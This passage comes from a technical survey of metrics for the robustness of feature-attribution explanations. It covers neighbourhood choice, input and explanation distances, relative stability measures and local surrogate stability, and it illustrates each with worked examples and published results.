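Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola write that the alteration should be too subtle to change the prediction much, but neither of their formulas includes this condition. Later work often adds it by requiring both inputs to have the same predicted class. *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) includes this requirement when it presents the 2018 formula. *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (Bhatt, Weller and Moura, 2020) uses real examples and defines the neighbourhood of x as the data points within a radius r that have the same prediction as x. The review *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) reports advice to check that the model's output has stayed the same before comparing explanations.

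The reason for comparing only inputs with the same predicted class is easiest to see near a decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. Suppose a model gives class A the score x and class B the score −x, and predicts the class with the higher score. The attribution is the gradient of the predicted class's score, which is 1 for positive x and −1 for negative x. Moving the input from 0.01 to just below zero changes the attribution by 2, almost 200 times the distance moved. The model is linear, and the attribution changes only because it now explains a different class. The Lipschitz constant is 0 if the researcher either compares only inputs with the same predicted class or explains class A's score at both inputs. Ivankay and colleagues require the same predicted class and also explain the same label throughout.

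The rule of comparing only inputs with the same prediction removes part of the neighbourhood of inputs near the decision boundary. If the boundary is at 0 and the radius is 0.1, the input 0.01 keeps only 55% of its neighbourhood. Removing neighbours can lower a maximum but never raise it, so inputs close to a boundary may look more robust simply because fewer neighbours are compared. In the ReLU example, the constant at −0.001 with a radius of 0.2 depends on where the boundary lies. If the model predicts "yes" whenever f(x) is above 0.5, every neighbour is a "no", so the rule excludes none of them and the constant is 1,000. If it predicts "yes" whenever f(x) is above 0, the rule excludes every neighbour past the kink and the constant drops to 0.

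A model can treat two inputs differently even when it assigns them the same class. For example, its confidence can fall from 99% to 51% without changing the predicted class. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack that also keeps the model's output similar. Even a similar output may not guarantee that the model treats the inputs alike. Agarwal and colleagues trained a small two-layer network on a toy dataset and altered some test inputs without changing their predicted class. Inside the network, the representations of some altered inputs were far from those of the originals and resembled those of the other class. Agarwal and colleagues argue that an explanation should change when the model's behaviour does, even if the label stays the same. If so, a high ratio under the same-class rule can be a sign of a faithful explanation.

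The rule also leaves out a different failure, in which the class changes but the explanation does not. *SAFARI* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) searched for both failures around 100 MNIST digits. Among altered digits that the network still classified correctly, the least similar attributions had an average correlation of 0.06 with the originals. Among misclassified digits, the most similar attributions had an average correlation of 0.93. Dropping the same-class rule would not reveal this second failure, because the local Lipschitz constant and max-sensitivity both measure the largest change in the attribution. Finding it requires a separate search for the smallest change among misclassified inputs.

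### The radius

Increasing the radius never lowers the local Lipschitz constant or max-sensitivity, because it adds pairs without removing any. But it can raise them abruptly. For the ReLU unit at −0.1, both measures are 0 at any radius up to 0.1. Just above 0.1, the constant is almost 10 and max-sensitivity is 1. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used ε = 0.1, which would give a constant of 0 at −0.1 and about 10 at −0.099.

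The shape of the neighbourhood also matters, because two papers that report the same radius may cover very different neighbourhoods. For the search over altered inputs, they replaced the ball with a box, in which each feature may change by up to ε, because a box is easier to search. The corners of the box are much farther than ε from the original input. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so changing every pixel by 0.1 gives a Euclidean distance of 0.1 × √784 = 2.8.

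One way to choose a radius is to base it on the distance between classes. Huang and colleagues use r-separation, which holds when examples of different classes are at least 2r apart, so that balls of radius r around them do not overlap. Their radii were 0.3 for MNIST, 0.03 for CIFAR-10 and 0.05 for CelebA, a set of face pictures. An alteration within such a radius is unlikely to turn the input into a genuine member of another class, but it isn't necessarily subtle. If pixels range from 0 to 1 and the limit applies to each pixel, the MNIST radius allows a change of about 77 of 255 grey levels, which is easy to see. The CIFAR-10 radius allows about 8 levels, the same limit that Ghorbani and colleagues used in their attack on ImageNet photographs.

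Wang and colleagues point out that the gradient of a ReLU network usually keeps its direction only in an extremely small neighbourhood, so a radius small enough to give a good result is too small for most practical purposes. They tested attacks that changed each pixel by at most 2, 4, 8 or 16 and combined the results into an area under a curve, with the limits on a logarithmic scale so that each doubling counted equally. The combined score does not depend on a single radius, but it still depends on the range chosen.

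For a test of deception, the natural upper limit on the change to an input is the largest change that readers fail to notice. A developer who wants to know whether ordinary measurement error could alter the explanations should instead use the size of that error as the limit.

### Worst case, average or percentile

A researcher has to summarise the results twice, first over each input's neighbours and then over the inputs. Ivankay and colleagues, for example, take the worst case among each input's neighbours and average these worst cases over the dataset.

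The main alternative to taking the maximum over the neighbours is average sensitivity, in which Bhatt and colleagues weight the neighbours by a probability distribution centred on the input. For the ReLU unit with a radius of 0.2 and equal weights, it is about 0.50 at −0.001 and 0.25 at −0.1, because about half of the ball lies past the kink at the first input and a quarter at the second. Average sensitivity therefore separates two inputs that have the same max-sensitivity, without dividing by anything.

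An average can hide harmful alterations when they are rare. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) therefore keeps the maximum, since a single large deviation can reveal a weakness even when average behaviour is acceptable. Huang and colleagues measured how rare such deviations can be by estimating the share of the ball in which the class stays the same but the correlation between the attributions falls below 0.4. In one test on ten MNIST digits, the natural logarithm of this share averaged −12.25, which corresponds to roughly one altered image in 209,000. A mean over a few thousand random alterations would probably include none of these images. This may be acceptable if random noise is the only danger, but an attacker needs to find only one such image.

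An average of worst cases over the inputs can be unstable for a different reason. Suppose the inputs to the ReLU unit are evenly spaced between −0.2 and 0, and the radius is again 0.2. An input at distance a from the kink has a local Lipschitz constant of 1/a.

| Number of inputs | Mean constant | Median | 90th percentile | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33 | 10 | 50 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 44 | 10 | 50 | 10,000 |
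| 10,000 | 56 | 10 | 50 | 100,000 |

The mean keeps rising without limit as the sample grows, because the integral of 1/a diverges at zero. Two researchers studying the same model with different sample sizes would therefore report different means. The median and the 90th percentile stay the same. Agarwal and colleagues compare attribution methods by their medians and put a lower limit on the ratio's denominator to prevent division by zero. With a lower limit of 0.01, no constant in this example could exceed 100, and the mean would be finite.

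A median doesn't depend on how bad the worst half of the inputs is, so a high percentile is a better summary when safety is the concern. Choosing the percentile means deciding how many unstable explanations are tolerable. Some definitions already include this tolerance, such as the one in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (2022), which requires the inequality to hold only for most pairs.

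The following table sets out the main options.

| Choice | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of inputs | The steepest change anywhere | Where explanations are steady |
| One input against its neighbours | How easily this explanation changes | Instability between other nearby inputs |
| All pairs within a ball | Any jump nearby | How large or how close the jump is |
| Real examples only | Conflicting explanations of similar real cases | Alterations absent from the sample |
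| Same predicted class | Changes that the class does not account for | Unchanged explanations of wrong predictions |
| Small radius | Effects of subtle alterations | Jumps just outside it |
| Maximum over neighbours | Rare but severe changes | How common they are |
| Average over neighbours | Typical effect of noise | Rare changes an attacker could find |
| Mean over inputs | Overall level, if no few inputs dominate | Whether a few inputs dominate |
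| Percentile over inputs | A level that most inputs stay below | How bad the remaining inputs are |

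## How to measure the size of the alteration

If two alterations change an attribution equally, the one with the smaller input distance counts more heavily against the method. The choice of distance therefore determines which alterations count as subtle. For images and tables, researchers usually use a norm, a formula that turns a list of changes into a single length. For texts, they compare meaning or fluency. Some measures instead use how much the alteration changed the computation inside the model.

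### Norms for images

Let δ₁, …, δₙ be the changes to the n features of an input. The two common norms are

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²) and ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|.

The L2 norm is the Euclidean distance, and every change adds to it. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. For an input with n values, the L2 distance is between 1 and √n times the L∞ distance. A colour photograph of 256 × 256 pixels has 196,608 colour values, so √n is about 443. If two researchers measured the same alterations, one with each norm, their ratios could differ by up to that factor.

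In *On the stability, correctness and plausibility of visual explanation methods*, Xu-Darme, Benois-Pineau and colleagues (2023) used photographs of this size, with colour values from 0 to 255, and allowed an L2 distance of 250, which they describe as roughly one pixel switched from white to black. The same distance spread evenly over the picture would change each colour value by 0.56 of a level. A reader might spot the switched pixel but could not see the even change. If both alterations changed the attribution equally, their L2 ratios would be the same, but the L∞ ratio would be about 443 times higher for the even change.

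L∞ works better in this case but worse in others. For example, it gives the same size to changing one pixel by 8 levels and changing every pixel by 8 levels. Neither norm depends on how the changes are arranged. Both give the same size to brightening every pixel by 8 levels, which looks like slightly stronger light, and moving each pixel up or down by 8 at random, which covers a clear sky with grain. A norm is a reasonable guide to visibility only when comparing alterations of the same kind, such as random noise of different strengths.

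Rounding causes a smaller problem, because pixel values have to be whole numbers. The randomly altered photographs in this experiment ended up at an average distance of 306, beyond the limit of 250, and rounding probably explains much of the excess. The denominator should be calculated from the rounded image the model received.

### Feature scaling in tables

In tabular data the features have different units, and the choice of unit can reverse a result. Suppose a loan applicant is 50 years old and earns $40,000. Adding 5 years to her age changes the attribution by 0.2, and so does adding $500 to her income. In years and dollars, the income alteration is larger (500 against 5), so the explanation seems more robust to changes in income. If the standard deviations are 15 years and $20,000, then in standard deviations the age alteration is larger (0.33 against 0.025), and the explanation seems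 more robust to changes in age.

| How features are measured | Size of 5 years | Size of $500 | Ratio for 5 years | Ratio for $500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years and dollars | 5 | 500 | 0.04 | 0.0004 |
| Years and thousands of dollars | 5 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.4 |
| Standard deviations | 0.33 | 0.025 | 0.6 | 8 |
| Share of the original value | 0.10 | 0.0125 | 2 | 16 |

If income is measured in dollars, the change in age is the worse case by a factor of 100, but if it is measured in thousands of dollars, the change in income is worse by a factor of 10. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation removes the units, so a change counts as small if it is small compared with the differences between applicants.

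Agarwal and colleagues instead divide each change by the feature's original value. This also removes the units, but the result then depends on where the feature's scale puts zero. For example, if the explanation is the gradient of the ReLU unit max(0, x), altering x from 0.001 to −0.001 changes the input by 200% and the attribution by 100%, from 1 to 0, so the ratio of the percentages is 0.5. If 100 is added to every recorded value of x and the model is adjusted to match, the same alteration changes the input by only 0.002%, and the ratio becomes 50,000. Converting temperature data from Celsius to Kelvin moves zero in the same way.

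Percentage change is undefined for a feature whose value is exactly 0. This may explain an odd result from Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*. They applied the percentage formula to uncertainty attributions, which score how much each feature contributes to the model's uncertainty, and nearly every method got a value of 0.000 on MNIST. They suggest that the measure may be too insensitive for images or that the attributions may really be that steady. Another possible cause is the black background that makes up most of an MNIST image. If the data store black as 0, the software has to replace the zero with a tiny number. Dividing by that number makes the input change enormous, which shrinks the ratio to almost 0.

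### Distances between texts

Counting changed letters is a poor way to compare texts, because words such as "now" and "not" differ by only one letter but have different meanings. Ivankay and colleagues therefore propose measures of meaning, fluency and grammar instead.

They measure the change in meaning by the cosine distance between sentence embeddings, computed with two encoders. The Universal Sentence Encoder is the usual choice in research on attacks, but it no longer scores highest on STSBenchmark, a standard test of how well a model judges whether sentences mean the same thing. They therefore added MiniLM, a small encoder that comes close to the best results on that test and needs little compute. The newer of the two attacks they compared outperformed the older one by about the same margin with either encoder.

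Both encoders share a weakness, because similarity of meaning differs from what a reader notices. One news item concerns Pittsburgh's quarterback, Ben Roethlisberger, and a rival team's winning streak. The newer attack changed "ben vs. the streak" to "ben vs. the steelers", which is Pittsburgh's own team, and "week" to "playoffs". The similarity was 0.97, the correlation between the word scores fell to 0.02 and k was 14.9. The altered text reads smoothly, but a football fan would see at once that it is wrong. The older attack produced "hoodwink at the zou: suis vs. the wave", with a similarity of 0.9 and a k of 3.4. The cosine distance correctly ranks the fluent text as closer to the original than the gibberish, but it doesn't reflect that the fluent text is false.

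Text length also affects the measurement. Replacing one word usually moves the embedding of a short film review further than that of a long article, so the same replacement tends to produce a higher k in a long text. The datasets in this study range from 32 to 512 tokens (words or parts of words) per text. Some of the increase in k is justified because readers also overlook more in a long text, but nobody has shown that the two effects are equally large.

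For fluency, Ivankay and colleagues use perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text. Fluent text has a low perplexity. With PP for the perplexity under GPT-2, an older language model, the input distance is

d_s(s̃, s) = (PP(s̃) − PP(s)) / (PP(s) + ε).

This measure is not a distance. In the following table, the hypothetical original text has a perplexity of 50, and each altered version changes the attribution by 0.3.

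| Perplexity of the altered text | Input "distance" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.20 | 1.5 |
| 51 | 0.02 | 15 |
| 50 | 0 | undefined |
| 45 | −0.10 | −3 |

The version with a perplexity of 45 is more fluent than the original and perhaps the hardest to notice, yet it has the lowest ratio, so a maximum would never select it. The formula's result also depends on direction, since going from 50 to 60 is an increase of 20% and going back is a decrease of 17%. Every negative value is also below the neighbourhood's limit, so a completely unrelated sentence would count as a neighbour if GPT-2 predicted it better than the original.

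Ivankay and colleagues give no rule for zero or negative increases in perplexity. The ε in the formula only protects against an original perplexity of 0, which cannot occur because perplexity is never below 1. Their search picks replacement words by attribution distance alone, so a negative increase would not disrupt the search, but it would distort the average k. The newer attack draws its replacements from a language model, so it is more likely than the older one to produce increases close to zero. A few very small denominators could account for some of its large advantage on this measure.

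Anyone who recomputes the measure should also use the standard definition of perplexity, which averages −log p over the words, where p is the probability that the language model assigns to each word. The formula printed in the paper multiplies each −log p by p, so a bizarre word with a probability of 0.001 would add only 0.01 to the exponent, while an ordinary word with a probability of 0.5 would add 0.5. The published values presumably come from software that uses the standard definition.

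Taking the absolute value of the difference in perplexity would prevent negative distances, but equally fluent texts would still be at distance 0. A lower limit on the denominator would prevent infinite ratios, but the limit would then determine many of the results. Using perplexity as a filter is safer. The researcher discards altered texts whose perplexity rises by more than, say, 10%, and divides by the embedding distance for the rest.

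Ivankay and colleagues also count grammatical errors, using the grammar checker LanguageTool, because readers notice them easily. They report how many errors each attack adds but do not divide the change in the explanation by that number. Many good alterations add no errors, so the denominator would be zero, and an alteration that corrects a mistake would make it negative.

### Dividing by the change inside the model

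An alteration can be small by all these measures and still strongly affect the model. In *Rethinking Robustness* (2025), Kiourti, Singh and colleagues added random noise of up to 0.05 per pixel to an image, and the model misclassified about half of the noisy copies. With noise of up to 0.06, it misclassified 85%. Even when a copy keeps its class, the network may have processed it quite differently from the original. *A Survey of Explainable AI in Deep Visual Modeling* (2023) points out that the usual notion of stability assumes a smooth model and is problematic for any other kind.

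Agarwal and colleagues, who want explanations to follow the model's behaviour, build that behaviour into the denominator. They define three measures with the same numerator, the percentage change in the attribution:

P = ‖(e_x − e_x′) / e_x‖,

where e_x and e_x′ are the attributions for the original input x and the altered input x′, and the division is feature by feature. The measures are

relative input stability: RIS = max P / max(‖(x − x′)/x‖, ε_min)

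relative representation stability: RRS = max P / max(‖(L_x − L_x′)/L_x‖, ε_min)

relative output stability: ROS = max P / max(‖h(x) − h(x′)‖, ε_min).

The maximum in front of each fraction is over the altered inputs near x that have the same predicted class as x, and ε_min is the lower limit on the denominator. L_x is the hidden representation, the numbers that a layer inside the network computes from x. The logits h(x) are the raw class scores before the network converts them to probabilities. Although the measures are named for stability, a high value means low stability.

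Relative representation stability (RRS) is meant for cases where the network reaches the same label by activating different units. If an alteration changes the input by 1%, the hidden representation by 50% and the attribution by 60%, RIS is 60 and RRS is only 1.2. Relative output stability (ROS) can be computed without access to the network's internals, but it can fail to detect a change in which units activate if the logits stay the same. Its denominator is then close to zero, and the resulting high score makes the explanation look unstable even if it changed because the network's computation did. The dog photograph whose "bull mastiff" probability stayed within 0.0001 of its original value would probably get a very high ROS, whatever happened inside the network.

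Agarwal and colleagues tested seven methods: plain gradients, gradients multiplied by the input, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, LIME, SHAP and, as a control, random scores. They used three datasets, German Credit (1,000 bank clients), COMPAS (18,876 defendants) and Adult (48,842 records for predicting whether someone earns over $50,000). They trained a logistic regression and a neural network with one hidden layer of 100 units on each dataset. They then made 50 altered copies of each of 100 test points by adding noise to the continuous features and occasionally changing the binary ones.

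No method was completely stable. SmoothGrad did best on average on the representation and output measures, by 12.7%, but it averaged over noise with the same setting (0.05) as the noise in the test, which may have favoured it. For every method, the median RIS was lower than the median RRS and ROS, but this difference is not very informative about the explanations because the denominators are in different units. A percentage change in the input isn't directly comparable to a difference in logits, so each measure is useful only for comparing methods or models.

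Schiller and colleagues give reason to be cautious even about that. On a dataset of wines with 11 measured properties, SHAP had by far the best RIS, about 4.5, while the gradient-based methods had values between 24 and 46. But when they ran SHAP repeatedly on the same wine, the rank correlation between the uncertainty attributions was close to 0, meaning that SHAP ordered the features almost at random. They also found that a few extreme values dominated the averages and that the ranking of the methods changed a great deal from one wine to the next.

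An inequality connects the input and representation measures. With one input feature and one hidden unit h₁, and leaving ε_min aside, it takes one step. If L₁ is the Lipschitz constant of the first layer, a change of |Δx| in the input changes the hidden unit by at most L₁ · |Δx|, and therefore

RIS ≤ L₁ · (|x| / |h₁(x)|) · RRS.

The paper prints the fraction upside down, although its preceding step leads to this form. The inequality shows how a low RRS can coexist with a high RIS. The attribution may follow the hidden layer closely while the hidden layer changes too much in response to the input, which a large L₁ permits.

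Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola had already moved the denominator into the model in their 2018 work on self-explaining networks. Such a network first turns the input into a few concepts h₁(x), …, hₖ(x), which for a handwritten digit might correspond to strokes. It then computes a relevance score θᵢ(x) for each concept and predicts with the sum of the products θᵢ(x) · hᵢ(x). The relevance scores are the explanation, so they refer to concepts and not to single pixels. For inputs x near x₀, the scores should satisfy

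‖θ(x) − θ(x₀)‖ ≤ L · ‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖.

The corresponding ratio divides the change in the relevance scores by the change in the concepts. This is easier to defend than dividing by the change in an arbitrary hidden layer, because the reader of the explanation also sees the concepts and can tell when they have changed. The ratio still depends on how well the network has learned the concepts. If an invisible change to the pixels makes the network detect a different set of strokes, the denominator is large, so the ratio can stay small even when the explanation is completely different.

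### Penalising only changes that the model does not share

The Lipschitz ratio cannot detect a method that always returns the same scores, whatever the denominator. *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* (2019) raises this objection and adds that a high ratio may only reflect variation in the model's decision boundary near the input.

Xu-Darme and colleagues answer both points by keeping the input distance in the denominator and putting the model into the numerator. Let g(X) be the logit of the class predicted for the original image X₀, and let s(X₀) be the attribution. Together they give a linear prediction of the model's output at any nearby image X:

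E_X₀(X) = s(X₀) · (X − X₀) + g(X₀).

An altered image X̃ gives a second prediction of the same kind, E_X̃. If both attributions describe the model well, the two predictions should agree at the midpoint m between the images. Local surrogate stability (LSS) is the largest disagreement relative to the distance:

LSS(X₀) = max |E_X₀(m) − E_X̃(m)| / ‖X₀ − X̃‖₂, over all X̃ within a radius of X₀.

For the model g(x) = x² and the inputs 1 and 1.2, the gradient is 2 at the first input and 2.4 at the second, so the Lipschitz ratio is 0.4/0.2 = 2. The prediction for the midpoint 1.1 is 1 + 2 × 0.1 = 1.2 from the first input and 1.44 − 2.4 × 0.1 = 1.2 from the second. These predictions agree, so the pair contributes 0 to the LSS. An attribution that is always 1 has a Lipschitz ratio of 0, but its predictions for the midpoint are 1.1 and 1.34, so the pair contributes 0.24/0.2 = 1.2 to the LSS. The two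 measures therefore rank the gradient and the constant attribution in opposite orders.

Xu-Darme and colleagues compared the measures using a ResNet, 50 photographs and 50 altered copies of each photograph. They made the copies either by random sampling or by an adversarial search for images that lower the logit. Two of their explanation methods were deliberately worthless. Fake-CAM marks the whole picture as important except the top-left corner, and CB-CAM always marks the centre.

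| Method | Lipschitz ratio, random | Lipschitz ratio, adversarial | LSS, random | LSS, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.64 | 10.51 | 0.00 | 0.39 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.90 | 8.99 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| SmoothGrad | 2.99 | 38.77 | 0.00 | 0.59 |
| FEM | 6.43 | 58.38 | 0.59 | 1.30 |
| Fake-CAM | 0.00 | 0.00 | 3.70 | 3.18 |
| CB-CAM | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.61 | 1.42 |

The Lipschitz ratio gives a perfect score to the two worthless methods, Fake-CAM and CB-CAM. LSS ranks Fake-CAM last by a wide margin, but it separates CB-CAM less clearly from FEM, a genuine method that derives its map from the network's internal features and produces the same map for every class.

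How severely LSS penalises a constant method depends on the size of the constant. If the attribution is always 0, each linear prediction is the model's output at its own image, and LSS equals the steepest change in the model's logit. Where the logit hardly changes, an all-zero explanation gets an excellent score. The same effect could make real methods look alike. In *There is More to Attention*, Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025) computed the Lipschitz ratio and LSS for seven methods on a vision transformer, a newer type of image classifier. On photographs of Mexican buildings, the Lipschitz ratios ranged from 1.76 to 13.5, but six of the seven methods had LSS values between 0.0019 and 0.0021. Either the model accounts for almost all the differences in the Lipschitz ratio, or the attributions contributed so little to the linear predictions that LSS was mostly measuring the model.

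LSS is also less sensitive to sudden flips in the explanation than the local Lipschitz constant is. For the ReLU unit with a radius of 0.2, the local Lipschitz constant was 1,000 at −0.001 and 10 at −0.1, but LSS is 0.5 at both points because the two linear predictions nearly agree close to the kink.

Kiourti and colleagues changed the neighbourhood instead. They call two inputs similar if the logit of the predicted class differs by at most δ and the L2 distance is at most ρ. Their measure, Output Similarity-based Robustness (OSR), is the average attribution distance over such inputs, without dividing by the distance between inputs. They produce the inputs with a generative adversarial network, a pair of networks in which one makes images and the other is trained to tell them from real ones. They train it on about 1,500 copies of the image in question, which takes about 46 seconds for a CIFAR-10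 picture and three minutes for a chest X-ray.

The researchers wanted OSR to evaluate an attribution method independently of the model's quality. They trained a good model and a poor one on each of three image datasets; on CIFAR-10, the two models' accuracies were 83.9% and 56.9%. Bhatt and colleagues' sensitivity measure, which compares nearby inputs of the same class, ranked Integrated Gradients last for the good CIFAR-10 model and fourth for the poor one. OSR ranked the methods in the same order for both models on every dataset.

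A constant ranking is convenient but may be wrong, since a method may really be steadier on one model than on another. The limit on the logit was also generous, with δ set to 5 in the examples they show. With two classes, if one logit falls by 5 and the other stays the same, the model's confidence can drop from 99.9% to 87%, and the inputs still count as similar. The image generator's penalty, as printed, disappears once the logit has fallen by δ or more, so it pushes images towards the limit instead of keeping them within it. SmoothGrad came second for robustness in these tests and last for fidelity, so the measure still favoured an explanation that reflects the model poorly, even though it took similarity from the model.

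### When the model is the unstable part

A model-based denominator can give a good score to explanations of an unstable model, even when those explanations are of little use to the people affected by its predictions. Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan, and the attribution blames the applicant's income. She corrects a typing error that changes the income by 1%. The model refuses again, but the attribution now blames the number of her credit cards. If the hidden representation changed by 50% and the attribution scores by 60%, RRS is 1.2, and the explanation has faithfully tracked the change inside the model. The applicant still has two conflicting reasons for one refusal and doesn't know what to change. Ivankay and colleagues make a similar point about medical staff, who would neither understand nor trust a model that explained two seemingly identical records in different ways.

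Those who prefer model-based measures can reply that the fault lies with the bank's model, and that a steadier attribution method would give the applicant more consistent but less accurate explanations. This is a good reason to compute a model-based ratio alongside the input-based one. The input-based ratio describes what the applicant experiences, and the model-based ratio helps to find the cause. If a method does badly on both ratios compared with other methods on the same model, the developer should examine the method. If every method does badly on the input-based ratio but well on the model-based one, the model needs repair.

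Another reason for an auditor to insist on a distance between inputs is that the developer controls the model and can lower ROS and RRS without making the explanations any more stable. Multiplying all logits by 10 changes neither the predicted classes nor the percentage change in a logit's gradient, but it divides ROS by 10. Adding hidden units that react strongly to the input but have no connection to the output lowers RRS without changing any prediction or gradient.

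## How to measure the change in the explanation

Some attribution distances compare the scores themselves, while others compare only the order of the scores or which features score highest. The same two attributions may therefore be almost identical under one measure and completely different under another.

### Seven measures on one pair

Suppose an attribution method scores five features of a loan application, and slightly altering the application changes the scores as follows. The numbers are invented.

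| | Income | Debts | Age | Savings | Postcode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| After | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

The next table compares these two attributions. Its last column shows what the measures would give if the alteration had halved all five scores instead.

| Measure | Scores above | All scores halved |
|---|---|---|
| L2 distance | 0.07 | 0.34 |
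| Percentage change per feature, combined | 201% | 112% |
| Pearson correlation | 0.99 | 1 |
| Spearman rank correlation | 0.90 | 1 |
| Kendall rank correlation | 0.80 | 1 |
| Overlap of the top feature | 0% | 100% |
| Overlap of the top two features | 100% | 100% |

The percentage measure, which the relative stability formulas use, first divides each difference by the original score. Spearman's correlation is Pearson's correlation applied to the ranks of the scores. Kendall's correlation is the share of feature pairs that keep their order minus the share that reverse it.

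The right measure depends on what the reader sees. If the bank tells applicants only the main reason for a refusal, this applicant first hears "income" and then "debts", so the overlap of the top feature measures the change she sees. A loan officer who sees all five scores would notice two nearly equal scores at the top both times, which fits the correlation of 0.99. Ivankay and colleagues chose a correlation because users often care only about the order of the features or the top few. That is a better reason to use a rank correlation than Pearson's, which also depends on the sizes of the scores.

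### Small scores

Almost all of the 201% comes from the postcode, the least important feature. If an attribution changes from (0.50, 0.01) to (0.50, 0.03), the second feature's score changes by 200%, but the L2 distance is only 0.02. If it changes to (0.25, 0.01) instead, the main reason loses half its score, yet the percentage change is only 50%, with an L2 distance of 0.25. Dividing the L2 distance by the length of the whole original attribution gives 4% for the first change and 50% for the second, which more sensibly ranks the second change as larger.

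Plain L2 distance makes methods with small scores look more robust. If one method's scores are always a tenth of another's, its Lipschitz constant is also a tenth, although both show the same relative importance. For the plain gradient, changing the units of the input also changes the constant. Recording pixels from 0 to 255 instead of from 0 to 1 makes the gradient 255 times smaller and the input distance 255 times larger. The ratio of explanation change to input distance therefore falls by a factor of 65,025, although the model and the heat map are the same.

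Scaling all attributions to length 1 before comparing them removes this advantage, but it also magnifies changes in attributions whose entries are all close to zero. The change from (0.001, 0) to (0, 0.001) then counts as much as the change from (1, 0) to (0, 1).

The choice of distance can change which model looks most robust. Wang and Kong (2023), in *A Practical Upper Bound for the Worst-Case Attribution Deviations*, attacked the explanations of six networks for MNIST digits, each trained with a different defence. The network with ordinary adversarial training, which uses altered inputs meant to cause misclassification, had the smallest mean L2 distance between the old and new attributions (0.35). The network trained with AdvAAT had the largest L2 distance (1.63) but the smallest mean angle (11.3°). The one trained with TRADES+IGR had the highest Kendall correlation (0.45) but the largest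 angle (17.6°).

This is surprising, because *Exploiting the Relationship Between Kendall's Rank Correlation and Cosine Similarity* (2022) proves that a smaller angle goes with a higher expected Kendall correlation. The theorem is about an expected value, so individual networks can deviate from it. Kendall's correlation also weights every pair of pixels equally, including pairs of the hundreds of background pixels with scores near zero, while the angle depends mostly on the highest scores.

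### Correlation distances are squared distances

The cosine of the angle between two attributions a and b does not depend on their lengths. Let u = a/‖a‖ and v = b/‖b‖ be the same attributions scaled to length 1. Then

‖u − v‖² = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² − 2u·v = 2 − 2cos(a, b),

and therefore

(1 − cos(a, b))/2 = ‖u − v‖²/4.

The left side is a common form of cosine distance and equals a quarter of a squared Euclidean distance. (1 − PCC)/2 also equals a quarter of a squared Euclidean distance, because the Pearson correlation is the cosine after subtracting each list's mean from its entries, as *Metric distances derived from cosine similarity and Pearson and Spearman correlations* (2012) points out.

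This affects the robustness constant k for texts, which usually divides (1 − PCC)/2 by (1 − cosine)/2 for two sentence embeddings. If u and v are now the centred and scaled attributions, and p and q are the scaled embeddings, the ratio for one altered text is

(‖u − v‖²/4) / (‖p − q‖²/4) = (‖u − v‖ / ‖p − q‖)².

It follows from the published formulas that k is the square of an ordinary Lipschitz ratio, except when the denominator is the change in perplexity. For the "intel" news item, the reported values of 20 and 4 correspond to ordinary ratios of about 4.5 and 2. The subtle alteration is still worse, but by a factor of 2.2 instead of 5.

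A method's k is an average over texts, so squaring can change how methods rank, even though it never changes the order of two single cases or which altered text gives the maximum. Suppose one method has k = 16 on both of two texts, while another has 1 and 36. The first method has the lower average, 16 against 18.5. Without squaring, the values would be 4 and 4 for the first method and 1 and 6 for the second, so the second would have the lower average, 3.5 against 4.

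| | k for each text | Mean k | Square roots | Mean root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method 1 | 16, 16 | 16 | 4, 4 | 4 |
| Method 2 | 1, 36 | 18.5 | 1, 6 | 3.5 |

Method 1 is more robust if we compare the mean of k, but method 2 is more robust if we compare the mean of the ordinary ratios. Taking the square root for each text before averaging also makes texts with extreme values of k count less. If 99 texts have k = 4 and one has k = 10,000, the mean of k is about 104, but the mean of the square roots is about 3.

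Taking the square root also makes the measure satisfy the triangle inequality, which says that a detour can't be shorter than the direct route. *Pearson Distance is not a Distance* (2019) shows that 1 − PCC violates this inequality and that its square root satisfies it. Suppose an attribution changes in two steps. The correlation between the attributions before and after each step is 0.5, and the correlation between the first and last attributions is −0.5. The distance (1 − PCC)/2 is then 0.25 for each step but 0.75 for the whole change. If the input moves in a straight line, by a distance of 1 in each step and 2 overall, the ratio is 0.25 for each step and 0.375 overall. This breaks the rule that a straight path's ratio can't exceed that of its steepest step. With the square roots, the ratios are 0.5 for each step and 0.43 overall, so the rule holds.

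### Very small alterations

Dividing a cosine-type distance by an ordinary norm causes a different problem. If an attribution varies smoothly, halving a small alteration roughly halves the Euclidean distance between the attributions, which divides the cosine distance by about four. The denominator only halves, so the ratio roughly halves each time and tends to zero as the alteration shrinks.

For example, the attribution φ(x) = (cos x, sin x) turns at a constant rate as x increases. The table compares x = 0 with three altered inputs.

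| Input distance | L2 ratio | Ratio with (1 − cos)/2 | Ratio with its square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.025 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.0025 | 0.50 |

A formula from Wang and Kong leads to the same conclusion. If the L2 distance between two attributions is at most T, and T is no more than the length of the original attribution φ(x), then

1 − cos ≤ 1 − √(1 − T²/‖φ(x)‖²).

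The limit is about 0.005 when T is 10% of that length and about 0.00125 when T is 5%. For a smooth attribution, T shrinks in proportion to the alteration. Wang and Kong report angles in degrees, which avoids the problem because a small angle also shrinks in proportion.

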